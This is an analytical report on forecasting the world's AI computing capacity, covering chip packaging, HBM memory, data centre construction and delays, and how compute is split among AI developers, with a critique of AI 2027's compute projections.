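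Whether to apply the discount depends on how packages change. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that TSMC claims yields above 98% for its current largest packages, so it loses fewer than 2% of them to defects. These packages cover 5.5 reticles, a reticle being the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one step.

TSMC plans to make interposers as large as 9.5 reticles in 2027 and 14 in 2028. A 14-reticle interposer covers about 12,000 square millimetres, and a standard 300-millimetre wafer has about 70,700. Fewer than six would fit on a wafer even without gaps, and cutting rectangles from a circle wastes a good deal of space at the edge. A single defect would also ruin a much larger piece. A discount for manufacturing difficulty therefore seems more justified for 2028 than for 2026.

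Packaging was still scarce in 2026, as Dean predicted. In July, TSMC's Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In October, the company said that demand remained strong and promised to work with customers to provide enough capacity (Focus Taiwan, 2026, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

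### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a vertical stack of thin memory chips with connections running through them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Dean based his estimate on SK Hynix, which he said had about 60% of the market, and assumed the others would follow a similar trend.

His judgement that memory would be a bottleneck has held up better than his choice of SK Hynix as the company to watch. Kwon and Park (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판"*, report an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If so, SK Hynix has less than half the HBM market, and a forecast based on its factories alone could miss most of the growth.

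In October 2025, SK hynix expected tight HBM supply through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later, SK hynix (2026) expected memory demand to exceed supply through 2030, citing the difficulty of its newest manufacturing processes and the time it takes to build plants. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company considers its output "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting signed contracts and orders still under negotiation. Signed contracts alone cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

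SK Hynix sells memory, so it has an interest in convincing customers that memory will stay scarce. But the contracts include deposits, which customers wouldn't pay if they expected a glut. The forecast for 2030 is weaker evidence than the contracts for 2027 and 2028 because it depends on what SK Hynix's competitors build.

SK Hynix's revenue more than quadrupled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but this overstates its growth in output because memory prices were also rising. On its October earnings call, the company forecast growth of about 25% in 2027 for the whole market in DRAM, the general type of memory used to make HBM (Dong 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

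HBM production can grow faster than total DRAM production, which grows 1.25 times a year, only by taking a larger share of it. At Dean's rate of 1.65 times a year, HBM's share would have to rise by a factor of 1.65 / 1.25, or 1.32, each year. If HBM began at 20% of DRAM output (an invented figure), it would reach 26% after one year, 35% after two and 46% after three. Only the remainder would be available for products such as computers and phones. HBM also needs more manufacturing resources than ordinary memory for the same amount of storage, so the supply for other products would be tighter than these shares suggest.

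SK Hynix confirmed in October that some customers were moving from 12-layer HBM stacks back to 8-layer ones, because they wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could provide. Twenty-four memory chips make two 12-layer stacks or three 8-layer stacks, so the switch allows 50% more processors if memory is the bottleneck and each processor needs a fixed number of stacks. Dean had expected stacks to grow from 8 layers to 12 and then 16, making them harder to produce.

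Each of those processors has a third less memory, though the next generation's larger memory chips should make up much of the difference. The reduction doesn't affect an H100e count, so a forecaster could correctly estimate the computing power available for training but overestimate how many users the same chips can serve.

### What can raise output within three years

A new fab usually takes three to five years from decision to volume production. TSMC announced its second Arizona plant in December 2022 and now expects production to start in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later. Most plants approved today will therefore add to chip supply only in the final months of a three-year forecast, if at all. Output from a new plant also starts low and rises gradually.

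Some new plants can start production sooner. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, where it already has factories, with production due less than two years later, in the first half of 2028. SK Hynix plans to build the shells of new plants early and install equipment as demand requires, which should shorten later expansions. A forecaster should therefore include some new plants, but only those with a site, a construction schedule and equipment on order. TSMC says this equipment is in short supply.

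Packaging lines are quicker to add. Chen gives equipment lead times of at least seven to nine months, so equipment ordered in early 2027 could raise output before the end of that year if the building were ready.

Existing fabs can also switch customers. Smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that production moved to high-performance computing, the computing category would grow by about 10%, assuming revenue is roughly proportional to wafers. That increase would be worthwhile, but TSMC could make the switch only once, and many phone chips come from lines that would need converting first.

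Better yields are another one-time gain, which is larger when yields start low. Raising a yield from 80% to 90% gives 12.5% more working chips from the same materials. TSMC's current packages already yield 98%, so further improvement could add only about 2%. HBM yields may have more room to improve. SK Hynix says that yields for HBM4, its newest generation in mass production, have exceeded its plan, and it has raised the target.

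Large advance orders work more slowly. They give suppliers the confidence, and sometimes the money, to expand. Nvidia has said it may prepay suppliers. But an order by itself creates no new capacity. In a shortage, it immediately affects only which customer gets the chips, so adding up every company's orders would count some capacity twice.

### Orders as a second estimate

Chip designers' forecasts to investors can be used to estimate future output without counting wafers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia expects revenue to grow 75% in fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027. If computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, as Dean assumed, Nvidia would sell about 2.45 times as much computing power as in the previous year. Nvidia also plans to change its prices that year to recover higher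 costs. A 10% price increase would lower the estimate to about 2.2 times.

Nvidia's purchase commitments make the forecast more believable. By late October 2026 it had committed to buy $390 billion of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier, mostly because of long-term memory contracts. It expects to take $203 billion of this in fiscal 2028. It also expects a gross margin of 72–73%, so cost of goods sold should be 27–28% of revenue, and $203 billion of purchases would support about $740 billion of sales.

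That is close to Nvidia's forecast. Assuming fiscal 2027 began with a quarter of about $80 billion, the reported results and Nvidia's guidance for the last quarter bring the year to about $420 billion, and 75% growth gives $740 billion. Nvidia seems to have arranged nearly all the supply it needs, although some of these purchases are for products it will sell later. The guidance also depends on manufacturing capacity that Nvidia has yet to secure.

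Dean forecast Rubin's timing well, expecting mass production in late 2026. In its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October, Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue. A late start would have left factories using the same scarce memory and packaging to make slower Blackwell chips, so the launch date affects total computing power even when the number of chips doesn't change.

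Broadcom has predicted that its AI chip revenue will double in 2027. Each new version of Google's TPU delivers more computing power per dollar, so the computing power Broadcom sells should more than double unless prices rise. Broadcom's larger announcements are less useful for forecasting. TechInsights' *Chip Observer* (2026) reports that Broadcom has unveiled a computing platform aimed at more than 20 gigawatts of capacity, but such a target doesn't show how many chips customers have ordered or when they will arrive.

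Both companies' forecasts imply somewhat faster growth than the doubling that packaging capacity suggests for 2028. The forecasts cover an earlier period, and Nvidia can grow faster than the industry by securing memory that its competitors wanted. The factory estimate is safer for projecting the world total.

### Chinese production

AI 2027 has been criticized for leaving out Chinese chip production, which is partly right. Dean's production model follows TSMC and SK Hynix and assumes that the rest of the market grows at a similar rate, so it doesn't model Huawei or SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, separately. He does include China when he divides up the world's stock, giving it around 12% throughout. He expects China's domestic production to grow quickly but stay about three years behind Nvidia in quality.

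The omission makes little difference to the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 530,000 H100e in 2025, about 5% of Dean's figure for world production that year. If Huawei doubled its output in both 2026 and 2027, it would make 2.1 million H100e in 2027, or 3.5% of Dean's 60 million. If it tripled its output each year, it would make 4.8 million, or 8%, which is still less than the uncertainty about TSMC's packaging.

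Huawei's output matters much more in a forecast of China's own computing power, especially if export controls tighten and imports fall. Such a forecast needs its own estimates of wafers, packaging and memory, because Chinese manufacturers face different limits. For example, export controls prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines. Manufacturers using older technology also need more silicon. If performance per unit of area improves by a factor of 1.35 each year, a manufacturer three years behind needs about 2.5 times as much chip area for the same computing power, before allowing for any difference in yields.

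Chinese chips also use more electricity for the same compute. The Europe 2031 forecast puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11.5% measured in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e, which implies that China's hardware uses roughly 2.5 times as much power per H100e as hardware elsewhere. An estimate of Chinese compute based on the power capacity of its data centres and American efficiency figures would therefore be about 2.5 times too high.

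## Projecting capacity from data centre construction and power

A finished AI chip adds no operating capacity until it is installed in a building with cooling and electricity. Large data centres usually take more than a year to build and are visible in satellite images, so a forecaster can see much of next year's capacity during construction. Epoch AI's public database of these sites shows how to turn such evidence into an estimate of computing power.

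### Measuring a site from outside

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. To distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse, it looks for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup diesel generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The cooling units are especially informative because nearly all the electricity that computers use becomes heat, so cooling capacity limits how much equipment a building can run.

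To estimate that capacity, Epoch AI fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs include the type of unit, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The power available to the computing equipment, known as IT power, is then:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists how much water the towers can handle, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

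The model is usually less accurate than this. Its other results are 77% to 118% of estimates from separate evidence. Errors at new sites may be larger, because Epoch AI tuned the model to some of that evidence. Overall, Epoch AI expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentifying the cooling equipment can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard buildings, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

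Permits and company statements fill some of these gaps. Air quality permits list the backup generators, which owners often size to carry the whole site, though less often at the largest sites. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas site where OpenAI uses Oracle's chips, estimates of each building's total power from six sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Permits also cover buildings that don't exist yet, but developers can change their plans after filing.

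Outsiders can check this arithmetic more easily than the image analysis behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

### Dating the buildings and counting the sites

By default, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. That leaves time to fit out the interior, install the server racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI delays the estimated opening until there is evidence of both.

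A finished roof therefore gives about five months' notice, and land clearing gives more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of total power. Much of the capacity that will open within a year should already be visible, but construction may not have started on a site that will open in three years.

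The database covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By early December its estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 it had covered only 13 sites and about 15%, so much of the growth in its total comes from researchers adding sites rather than companies building them.

Epoch AI uses chip sales to calculate the database's 46% coverage, so dividing the database's total by 46% doesn't give an independent estimate of the world's computing power. The result would also be very uncertain, varying by a factor of 2.6 across the 90% interval.

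### From megawatts to H100e

The first step is to separate IT power from total site power, which also includes cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI assumes that total power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 times for others. The second step is to divide IT power by the power each H100e needs:

$$\text{H100e} = \frac{\text{total site power}}{\text{ratio of total to IT power} \times \text{IT power per H100e}}$$

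The last term includes the chip's share of server and network power. A GB200 chip is rated at 1,200 watts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.74 to cover this other equipment. The chip counts as 2.53 H100e, so this comes to about 825 watts per H100e. Epoch AI's figures for Abilene, 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.019 million H100e, give 809 watts per H100e. xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis, which used the older H100, had 139 megawatts of IT power and 100,000 H100e in September 2024, or 1,390 watts per H100e.

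The table converts one gigawatt of total site power using the Colossus 1 and Abilene figures.

| Chip generation | IT power per H100e | Capacity if total is 1.4 × IT power | Capacity if total is 1.2 × IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,390 watts | 514,000 H100e | 600,000 H100e |
| GB200 | 809 watts | 883,000 H100e | 1.03 million H100e |

The newer chips provide 72% more computing power from the same electricity. If the gigawatt were IT power instead of total power, the site could hold 719,000 H100e of the older chips or 1.24 million H100e of the newer ones. An announcement of "a one-gigawatt data centre" could therefore mean about 0.5 to 1.2 million H100e, depending on the chips and on which kind of power the company meant.

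The power needed per H100e also depends on who designed the chips. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power for 818,000 H100e, or 1,268 watts per H100e. It has less computing capacity than Abilene despite having more power.

Owners can also upgrade existing buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects that one site will grow from 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts to 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. If the old chips stayed, another 705,000 H100e would have to run on the extra 158 megawatts, or 224 watts each. The projection seems to rely on much more efficient chips, replacement of the old ones, or both. A forecaster who counted only new buildings would miss any gain from replacement.

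These conversions use a site's maximum power. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity, so applying the same formula to a site's average electricity use would give a result 20–40% too low.

### Why the largest site's computing power grew faster than its electricity

Since mid-2024, the IT power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI, and the record for computing power has doubled every seven months. These rates equal growth of 2.3 and 3.3 times a year, so computing power per watt at the record-holding sites must have grown about 1.4 times a year.

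Better chips account for much of the gap between the two published trends, but the starting point also matters. Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the power record in August 2024, but its 237 megawatts supported only 80,000 H100e of older chips. Colossus 1 passed it in computing power the next month with 139 megawatts, but didn't take the power record until February 2025. Power doubled about every eight months between Colossus 1 in September 2024 and its successor, Colossus 2, which reached 946 megawatts in June 2026. The gap therefore overstates how quickly chips are becoming more efficient.

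Both trends also rest on few data points. Epoch AI fitted the computing trend to ten record-holders and tested it by adding random errors to their sizes and dates. The resulting growth estimates ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year.

For the next two years, construction plans are a better guide to capacity than the power trend. If the IT power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months from June 2026, it would reach about 4.7 gigawatts by May 2028. Epoch AI expects the largest site by then to be Fairwater Wisconsin, at less than 2.3 gigawatts. A site not yet started could in principle be larger, but its developer would have to build several gigawatts in about the time the fastest projects have taken to build one gigawatt.

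Epoch AI expects computing power to stay closer to its trend. In June 2026 it predicted that no site would have much more computing power than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, but that two sites with about 3.5 million H100e or more would then open within a few months. Planned power grows more slowly, so this forecast depends partly on the efficiency of chips that those sites don't yet have.

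### How five dated forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five US sites would pass one gigawatt of total power. The table compares those predictions with Epoch's later estimates, using Epoch's default ratios to convert IT power to total power where necessary.

| Site | Predicted month (2026) | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January | Passed between 9 February and 23 March |
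| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February | Passed between 6 April and 15 June |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March, borderline | 0.76–0.89 gigawatts in late 2026 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May | 0.81–0.95 gigawatts in late 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | July | Passed by 6 November |

New Carlisle was up to two months late, and Colossus 2 was between one and four months late. Prometheus appears to be at least six months late. Fairwater Atlanta may have been smaller than Epoch AI first thought, rather than late. Abilene's date is too imprecise to tell whether it was late, but there is no sign that any of the five was early. These projects were well funded, and construction was well under way when Epoch AI made its predictions, so delays at less advanced sites are likely to be longer.

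Even very short-term forecasts can slip. On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach about 820,000 H100e on 21 June. By September, it had moved the expected date to 19 October.

### Delay rates across the industry

Sightline Climate (2026), a research firm that tracks energy projects, expected 30–50% of the data centre capacity due in 2026 to be delayed beyond the end of the year. Developers worldwide had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts across about 140 projects, but only 5 gigawatts was under construction early in the year. The other 11 gigawatts had only been announced, although construction typically takes 12 to 18 months.

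The firm had found similar problems in 2025. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that 26% of the 110 projects due that year ran late, and some of the work continued into 2026. Developers postponed another 10% with little notice. Some accounts describe the 26% as a share of capacity rather than of projects.

Data centre capacity can grow quickly even when many projects are delayed. Nearly 6 gigawatts came online in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). If half of the 16 gigawatts planned for 2026 were delayed beyond that year, 8 gigawatts would still come online, about a third more than in 2025. If 30% were delayed, about 11 gigawatts would come online.

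However, Sightline's numbers are hard to reconcile. For 8 gigawatts to open in 2026, at least 3 would have to come from sites that showed no construction in February. Either those sites would have to be built unusually fast, or the firm had missed construction already under way.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, argue that Sightline missed a great deal of capacity, because two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves in the United States. Their own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for rented sites. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells a competing dataset, and a stable forecast can still be inaccurate. But an undercount would explain the inconsistency in Sightline's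 figures, so Sightline's figure of 5 gigawatts is probably too low.

Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) describes a Financial Times report on a separate satellite study by the analytics company SynMax. The study found that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late. Oracle planned a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, with delivery in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed six cleared plots and signs of building on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At a 1.2-gigawatt OpenAI site in Milam County, it could see only one building under construction.

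OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy replied that the projects were on schedule. The evidence for Shackelford favours SynMax, at least for the campus as a whole. In June, Epoch AI projected that the first 310,000 H100e would start operating there on 1 January 2027. With GB200-class chips, that is only about a quarter of the planned campus. The companies may have planned to open the buildings in stages, in which case their replies would be compatible with most of the site finishing late.

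### Delayed, cancelled or never begun

News reports often treat delays and cancellations as one category. Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's planned data centres would be delayed "or may never be built at all". Sightline forecast that this capacity would not open by the end of the year, so a site that opened in January 2027 would count as a miss.

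The difference between delays and cancellations is large when plans are growing. Suppose developers plan to open 10 gigawatts one year and 20 the next (invented numbers). If 30% of each year's capacity slips by a year, 17 gigawatts open in the second year, 14 on time and 3 delayed from the first, which is 15% below plan. If developers instead cancel that 30%, only 14 gigawatts open in the second year, which is 30% below plan.

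Many of the projects in these counts were never likely to open on their announced dates. Knuhtsen and colleagues give the example of Data City, a proposed 5-gigawatt campus. Its developer promised 300 megawatts in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project more credible once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power supply and approved permits. They place most of the others in 2028 or later.

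Forecasts should therefore be well below announced totals. For 2027, developers had announced 21.5 gigawatts but were building only about 6.3, according to figures in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). That article appeared in April 2026, so some of the remaining projects still had time to start and finish by the end of 2027. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) expects developers to build half of the proposed sites over 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that data centres will use 25% of the planned power, but this leaves out sites that open below their planned size. If those sites reached half their planned power on average, the total would be 37.5%.

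Sites already under construction can also run late. The cloud company Nebius expected 100 megawatts in New Jersey by the end of 2025, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that only about 25 megawatts had power in mid-December. The outer shell went up quickly, but late deliveries and slow mechanical and electrical work meant that the first 50-megawatt building took 10–11 months instead of the planned four. A forecast based on shell construction alone would have put the opening date too early.

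### Grid connections and equipment

Electricity is the biggest obstacle for many new sites. In several US metropolitan areas, a grid connection takes seven to ten years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. In early 2026, the developers of a quarter of the projects due that year had not disclosed where their power would come from. Electrical equipment is also scarce. Most critical items take over a year to arrive, and one transformer component takes three to five years.

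Developers can avoid the grid queue by generating power on site, but turbines are also scarce. Suppliers expected to deliver some turbines ordered in 2025 only between 2028 and 2030. Local conditions can cause further delays, as Oracle found at its Stargate site in New Mexico. Oracle first planned to use gas turbines, then switched to fuel cells after problems with air permits. Both plans needed a new gas pipeline, but the state refused to let it cross state land, and federal regulators opened a full review.

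In June 2026 Oracle still expected to deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of its first power to 2029. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists it reaching 1,750 megawatts of IT power in 2028. With GB200-class chips, that much power would support about 2.2 million H100e, enough to change a forecast of OpenAI's capacity considerably.

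When equipment is the bottleneck, cancelling a project doesn't necessarily reduce the total capacity built, because the next buyer can take the developer's place in the manufacturer's queue. Many cancelled projects had never ordered equipment. Their cancellation frees no manufacturing capacity, and a careful forecast would not have counted them.

### Combining buildings with chips

A building forecast and a chip forecast estimate the same computers from two directions. Operating capacity can't exceed either:

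$$\text{operating capacity} = \min\left(\text{chips delivered},\ \frac{\text{available IT power}}{\text{IT power per H100e}}\right)$$

Suppose suppliers have delivered 30 million H100e and data centres have 20 gigawatts of IT power (invented numbers). At 809 watts per H100e, the data centres can run 24.7 million, so the other 5.3 million can't be used until more power is available. With 30 gigawatts, the data centres could run 37 million, but only 30 million would exist. The chip and power estimates cover the same computers, so adding them together would count those computers twice. Similarly, a world total based on chip sales already includes the chips at Abilene, so adding Abilene to it would count them twice.

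The lower of the chip and power totals can still overstate capacity if the chips and power belong to different companies. If one company has 10 million H100e but power for 6 million, and another has 5 million but power for 9 million, chips and power both total 15 million H100e. Only 11 million can run unless the second company rents out its spare powered space.

A more practical problem is that records of data centre construction are incomplete. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, adding about 13 million H100e. Even if all the new chips were as efficient as the GB200 class, and total power were 1.3 times IT power, they would need about 14 gigawatts. Sightline counted less than 6 gigawatts of new data centres. Installation delays explain part of the gap, but smaller sites and space in existing buildings probably explain more. Treating the 6 gigawatts as a limit would wrongly imply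 that most of the new chips were idle.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by starting with the chips. It multiplies their rated power by 2.5 to cover everything else on a site, and estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts. A forecaster can compare this estimate with the available power. Until the building records are more complete, chip sales are the better basis for a world total.

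Site data can then help estimate the lag between a chip's sale and its first use.

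## From the world total to one developer's share

The world total includes chips that OpenAI can't use to train a model, such as those Meta uses to rank Instagram posts, those cloud companies rent to thousands of other businesses, and nearly all those running in China. A forecast for one AI company therefore needs an estimate of its share of operating capacity, and that share can rise or fall even when the world total is known exactly.

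### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e to TPUs.

All of these companies except Meta are major cloud providers, which rent chips to others. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, one of its main competitors, therefore both use Google's chips.

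Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers could use at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned the chips.

| Developer | H100e available | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough internal split |
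| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough internal split |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Known data centres |

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI together had about 3.5 million H100e. That was 22% of the world's operating capacity if chips take one quarter to install (16 million H100e in total), or 30% if they take two (12 million). Including the Google and Meta laboratories, the total was 6.1 million, or 38% and 51% of that capacity respectively. Recommendation systems, smaller developers and openly released models probably used much of the rest.

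### Estimating each developer's capacity

Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into chips by assuming that the company added each type of chip in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them that year. Suppose Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s and older A100s, and that each H100 uses 1,500 watts and each A100 uses 1,000, including their share of other equipment. Then 100 megawatts of new power would support 40,000 of each chip, with the H100s using 60% of the power.

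A second method, based on spending, gives nearly the same answer. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100e at that year's rental prices. This match suggests that the 1.9 gigawatts is IT power. If it were total site power, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, much less than its spending implies. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000.

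Anthropic hasn't published a comparable figure, so the estimate of its compute relies on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Amazon's Trainium2 chips probably used about half of that power. They provide 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for Anthropic's other chips. Using the average of 865, the estimate is 1.19 million H100e.

Anthropic's reported spending implies even less capacity than the memo does, even though OpenAI had an interest in making a competitor look small. Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet the memo gives it 74% as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper. At least 470,000 H100e were running at Amazon's New Carlisle site alone, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

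For DeepMind, the hard part is dividing up Google's chips. Google's finance chief said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business in 2025. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, so Epoch AI assigns 35% of it to DeepMind, along with 57% of the other half. The calculation is then:

$$4.98\text{M owned} \times 0.69\text{ operating} \times (0.5 \times 0.35 + 0.5 \times 0.57) \approx 1.58\text{M H100e}$$

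The 35% and 57% are largely guesses. The estimate for Meta depends on a similar guess that its AI laboratory gets about half of the company's chips and its recommendation systems get the rest. Neither estimate is precise enough to show whether Meta's laboratory had more compute than Anthropic.

### Counting each chip once

A chip's owner and the company renting it can both count it as theirs. Epoch AI assigns it to the company renting it, so a TPU that Google rents to Anthropic counts toward Anthropic's total, not DeepMind's.

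Cloud companies also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services, and it is less obvious which company should be counted as using the chips that run them. Anthropic pays for the computing and records all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes these chips in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI received only 20% of the revenue from Microsoft's service and didn't pay for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. Reversing either choice would change that company's estimate by roughly 10–25%. For a training forecast, it makes more sense to leave out the chips that run these services, because a developer may not be able to move them from serving customers to research.

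An owner's total can quickly become misleading, as it did for SpaceX, which now owns xAI. By mid-2026 its Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100e. Anthropic had rented all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, which left around 1.1 million for SpaceXAI, or less if Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 was already in use. Google agreed to rent roughly another 280,000 from October. Without any expansion, that would leave SpaceXAI with about 840,000 H100e, or 60% of what its parent owned.

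### The split in 2026

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5–6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If OpenAI kept its 1.74 million H100e and filled the new capacity with GB200-class chips at 809 watts of IT power per H100e, it would have 5.6–6.8 million H100e. If the 2.5-fold sales trend continues and installation takes one quarter, the world would have about 39 million H100e operating by then. OpenAI's share would therefore rise from 11% to 14–17% in a year.

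Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year. If so, GB200-class chips would give OpenAI about 14 million H100e, or 14% of the 98 million that would be operating worldwide if sales follow the same trend. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips would raise both figures. Reaching 12 gigawatts would therefore let OpenAI keep the share it is likely to reach in 2026, and perhaps increase it.

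### AI 2027's projection

Dean projected that the leading AI company, which he assumed would be OpenAI, would raise its share of the world's compute from about 5% at the end of 2024 to 15–20% at the end of 2027. In his model, the world's stock grows 2.25 times a year and the leader's share grows 1.5 times a year, so the leader's compute grows 3.4 times a year (2.25 × 1.5). Over three years that is a factor of 39, which takes OpenAI from 460,000 H100e to 18 million, out of a world total of 100 million.

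He gives two main reasons for the rising share. With revenue from AI products, OpenAI and Anthropic could pay for more compute and persuade Microsoft and Amazon to build it for them. The leading company would also start building its own data centres in late 2026, spending about $90 billion to acquire around 6% of the world's compute.

The share has risen at about the rate Dean expected. Epoch AI's central estimates of OpenAI's compute rose 4.5-fold during 2025, while the world's stock tripled, so OpenAI's share grew about 1.5-fold.

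Dean's assumption about Google looks much weaker. He expected Google to raise the share of its compute used for frontier AI from about 30% to 90% by the end of 2027. But Google said just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026, and it has since agreed to supply Anthropic with several more gigawatts of compute. Google would have to turn away most of its outside customers to reach 90%.

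### Why the share must stop rising

A share that grows 1.5 times a year from 18% would reach 100% in just over four years. Several companies growing at that rate together would reach the limit much sooner. In Dean's projection for the end of 2027, OpenAI has 20% of the world's compute, Google's frontier work 16%, xAI 12% and Meta's frontier work 6%, which total 54% without Anthropic. If all four shares kept growing 1.5 times a year, they would total 81% after one year and 122% after two.

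The practical ceiling on one developer's share of the world total is well below 100%. Dean puts China's share at about 13%, which American developers can't use. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and wouldn't willingly switch off the systems that choose its ads. Other cloud customers have multi-year contracts.

On Dean's numbers, once a developer's share stops rising, two years of growth would multiply its compute by about 5 (2.25²) instead of nearly 12 (3.4²). Extending OpenAI's recent growth to 2029 or 2030 would therefore give too high a figure unless chip production accelerated. The developer's compute would still grow, because even constant yearly spending adds new chips to the stock, and each year's chips are better than the last.

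### Converting a contract into chips

Announced contracts often give a price but no chip count. SpaceX's agreement with Google gives both, so it shows how unreliable a conversion from price can be. Google is renting 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year. If they are GB200-class chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they provide 110,000 × 2.53, or about 278,000 H100e, and Google is paying about $4.50 per H100e-hour.

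Three-year rental contracts cost about $1.30–1.60 per H100e-hour in August 2025. A forecaster who knew only the monthly payment and used the midpoint of that range would have estimated 870,000 H100e, more than three times the actual number. Rental prices had risen by about 30% in 2026, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Google probably paid extra for a large block of chips that it could use almost immediately.

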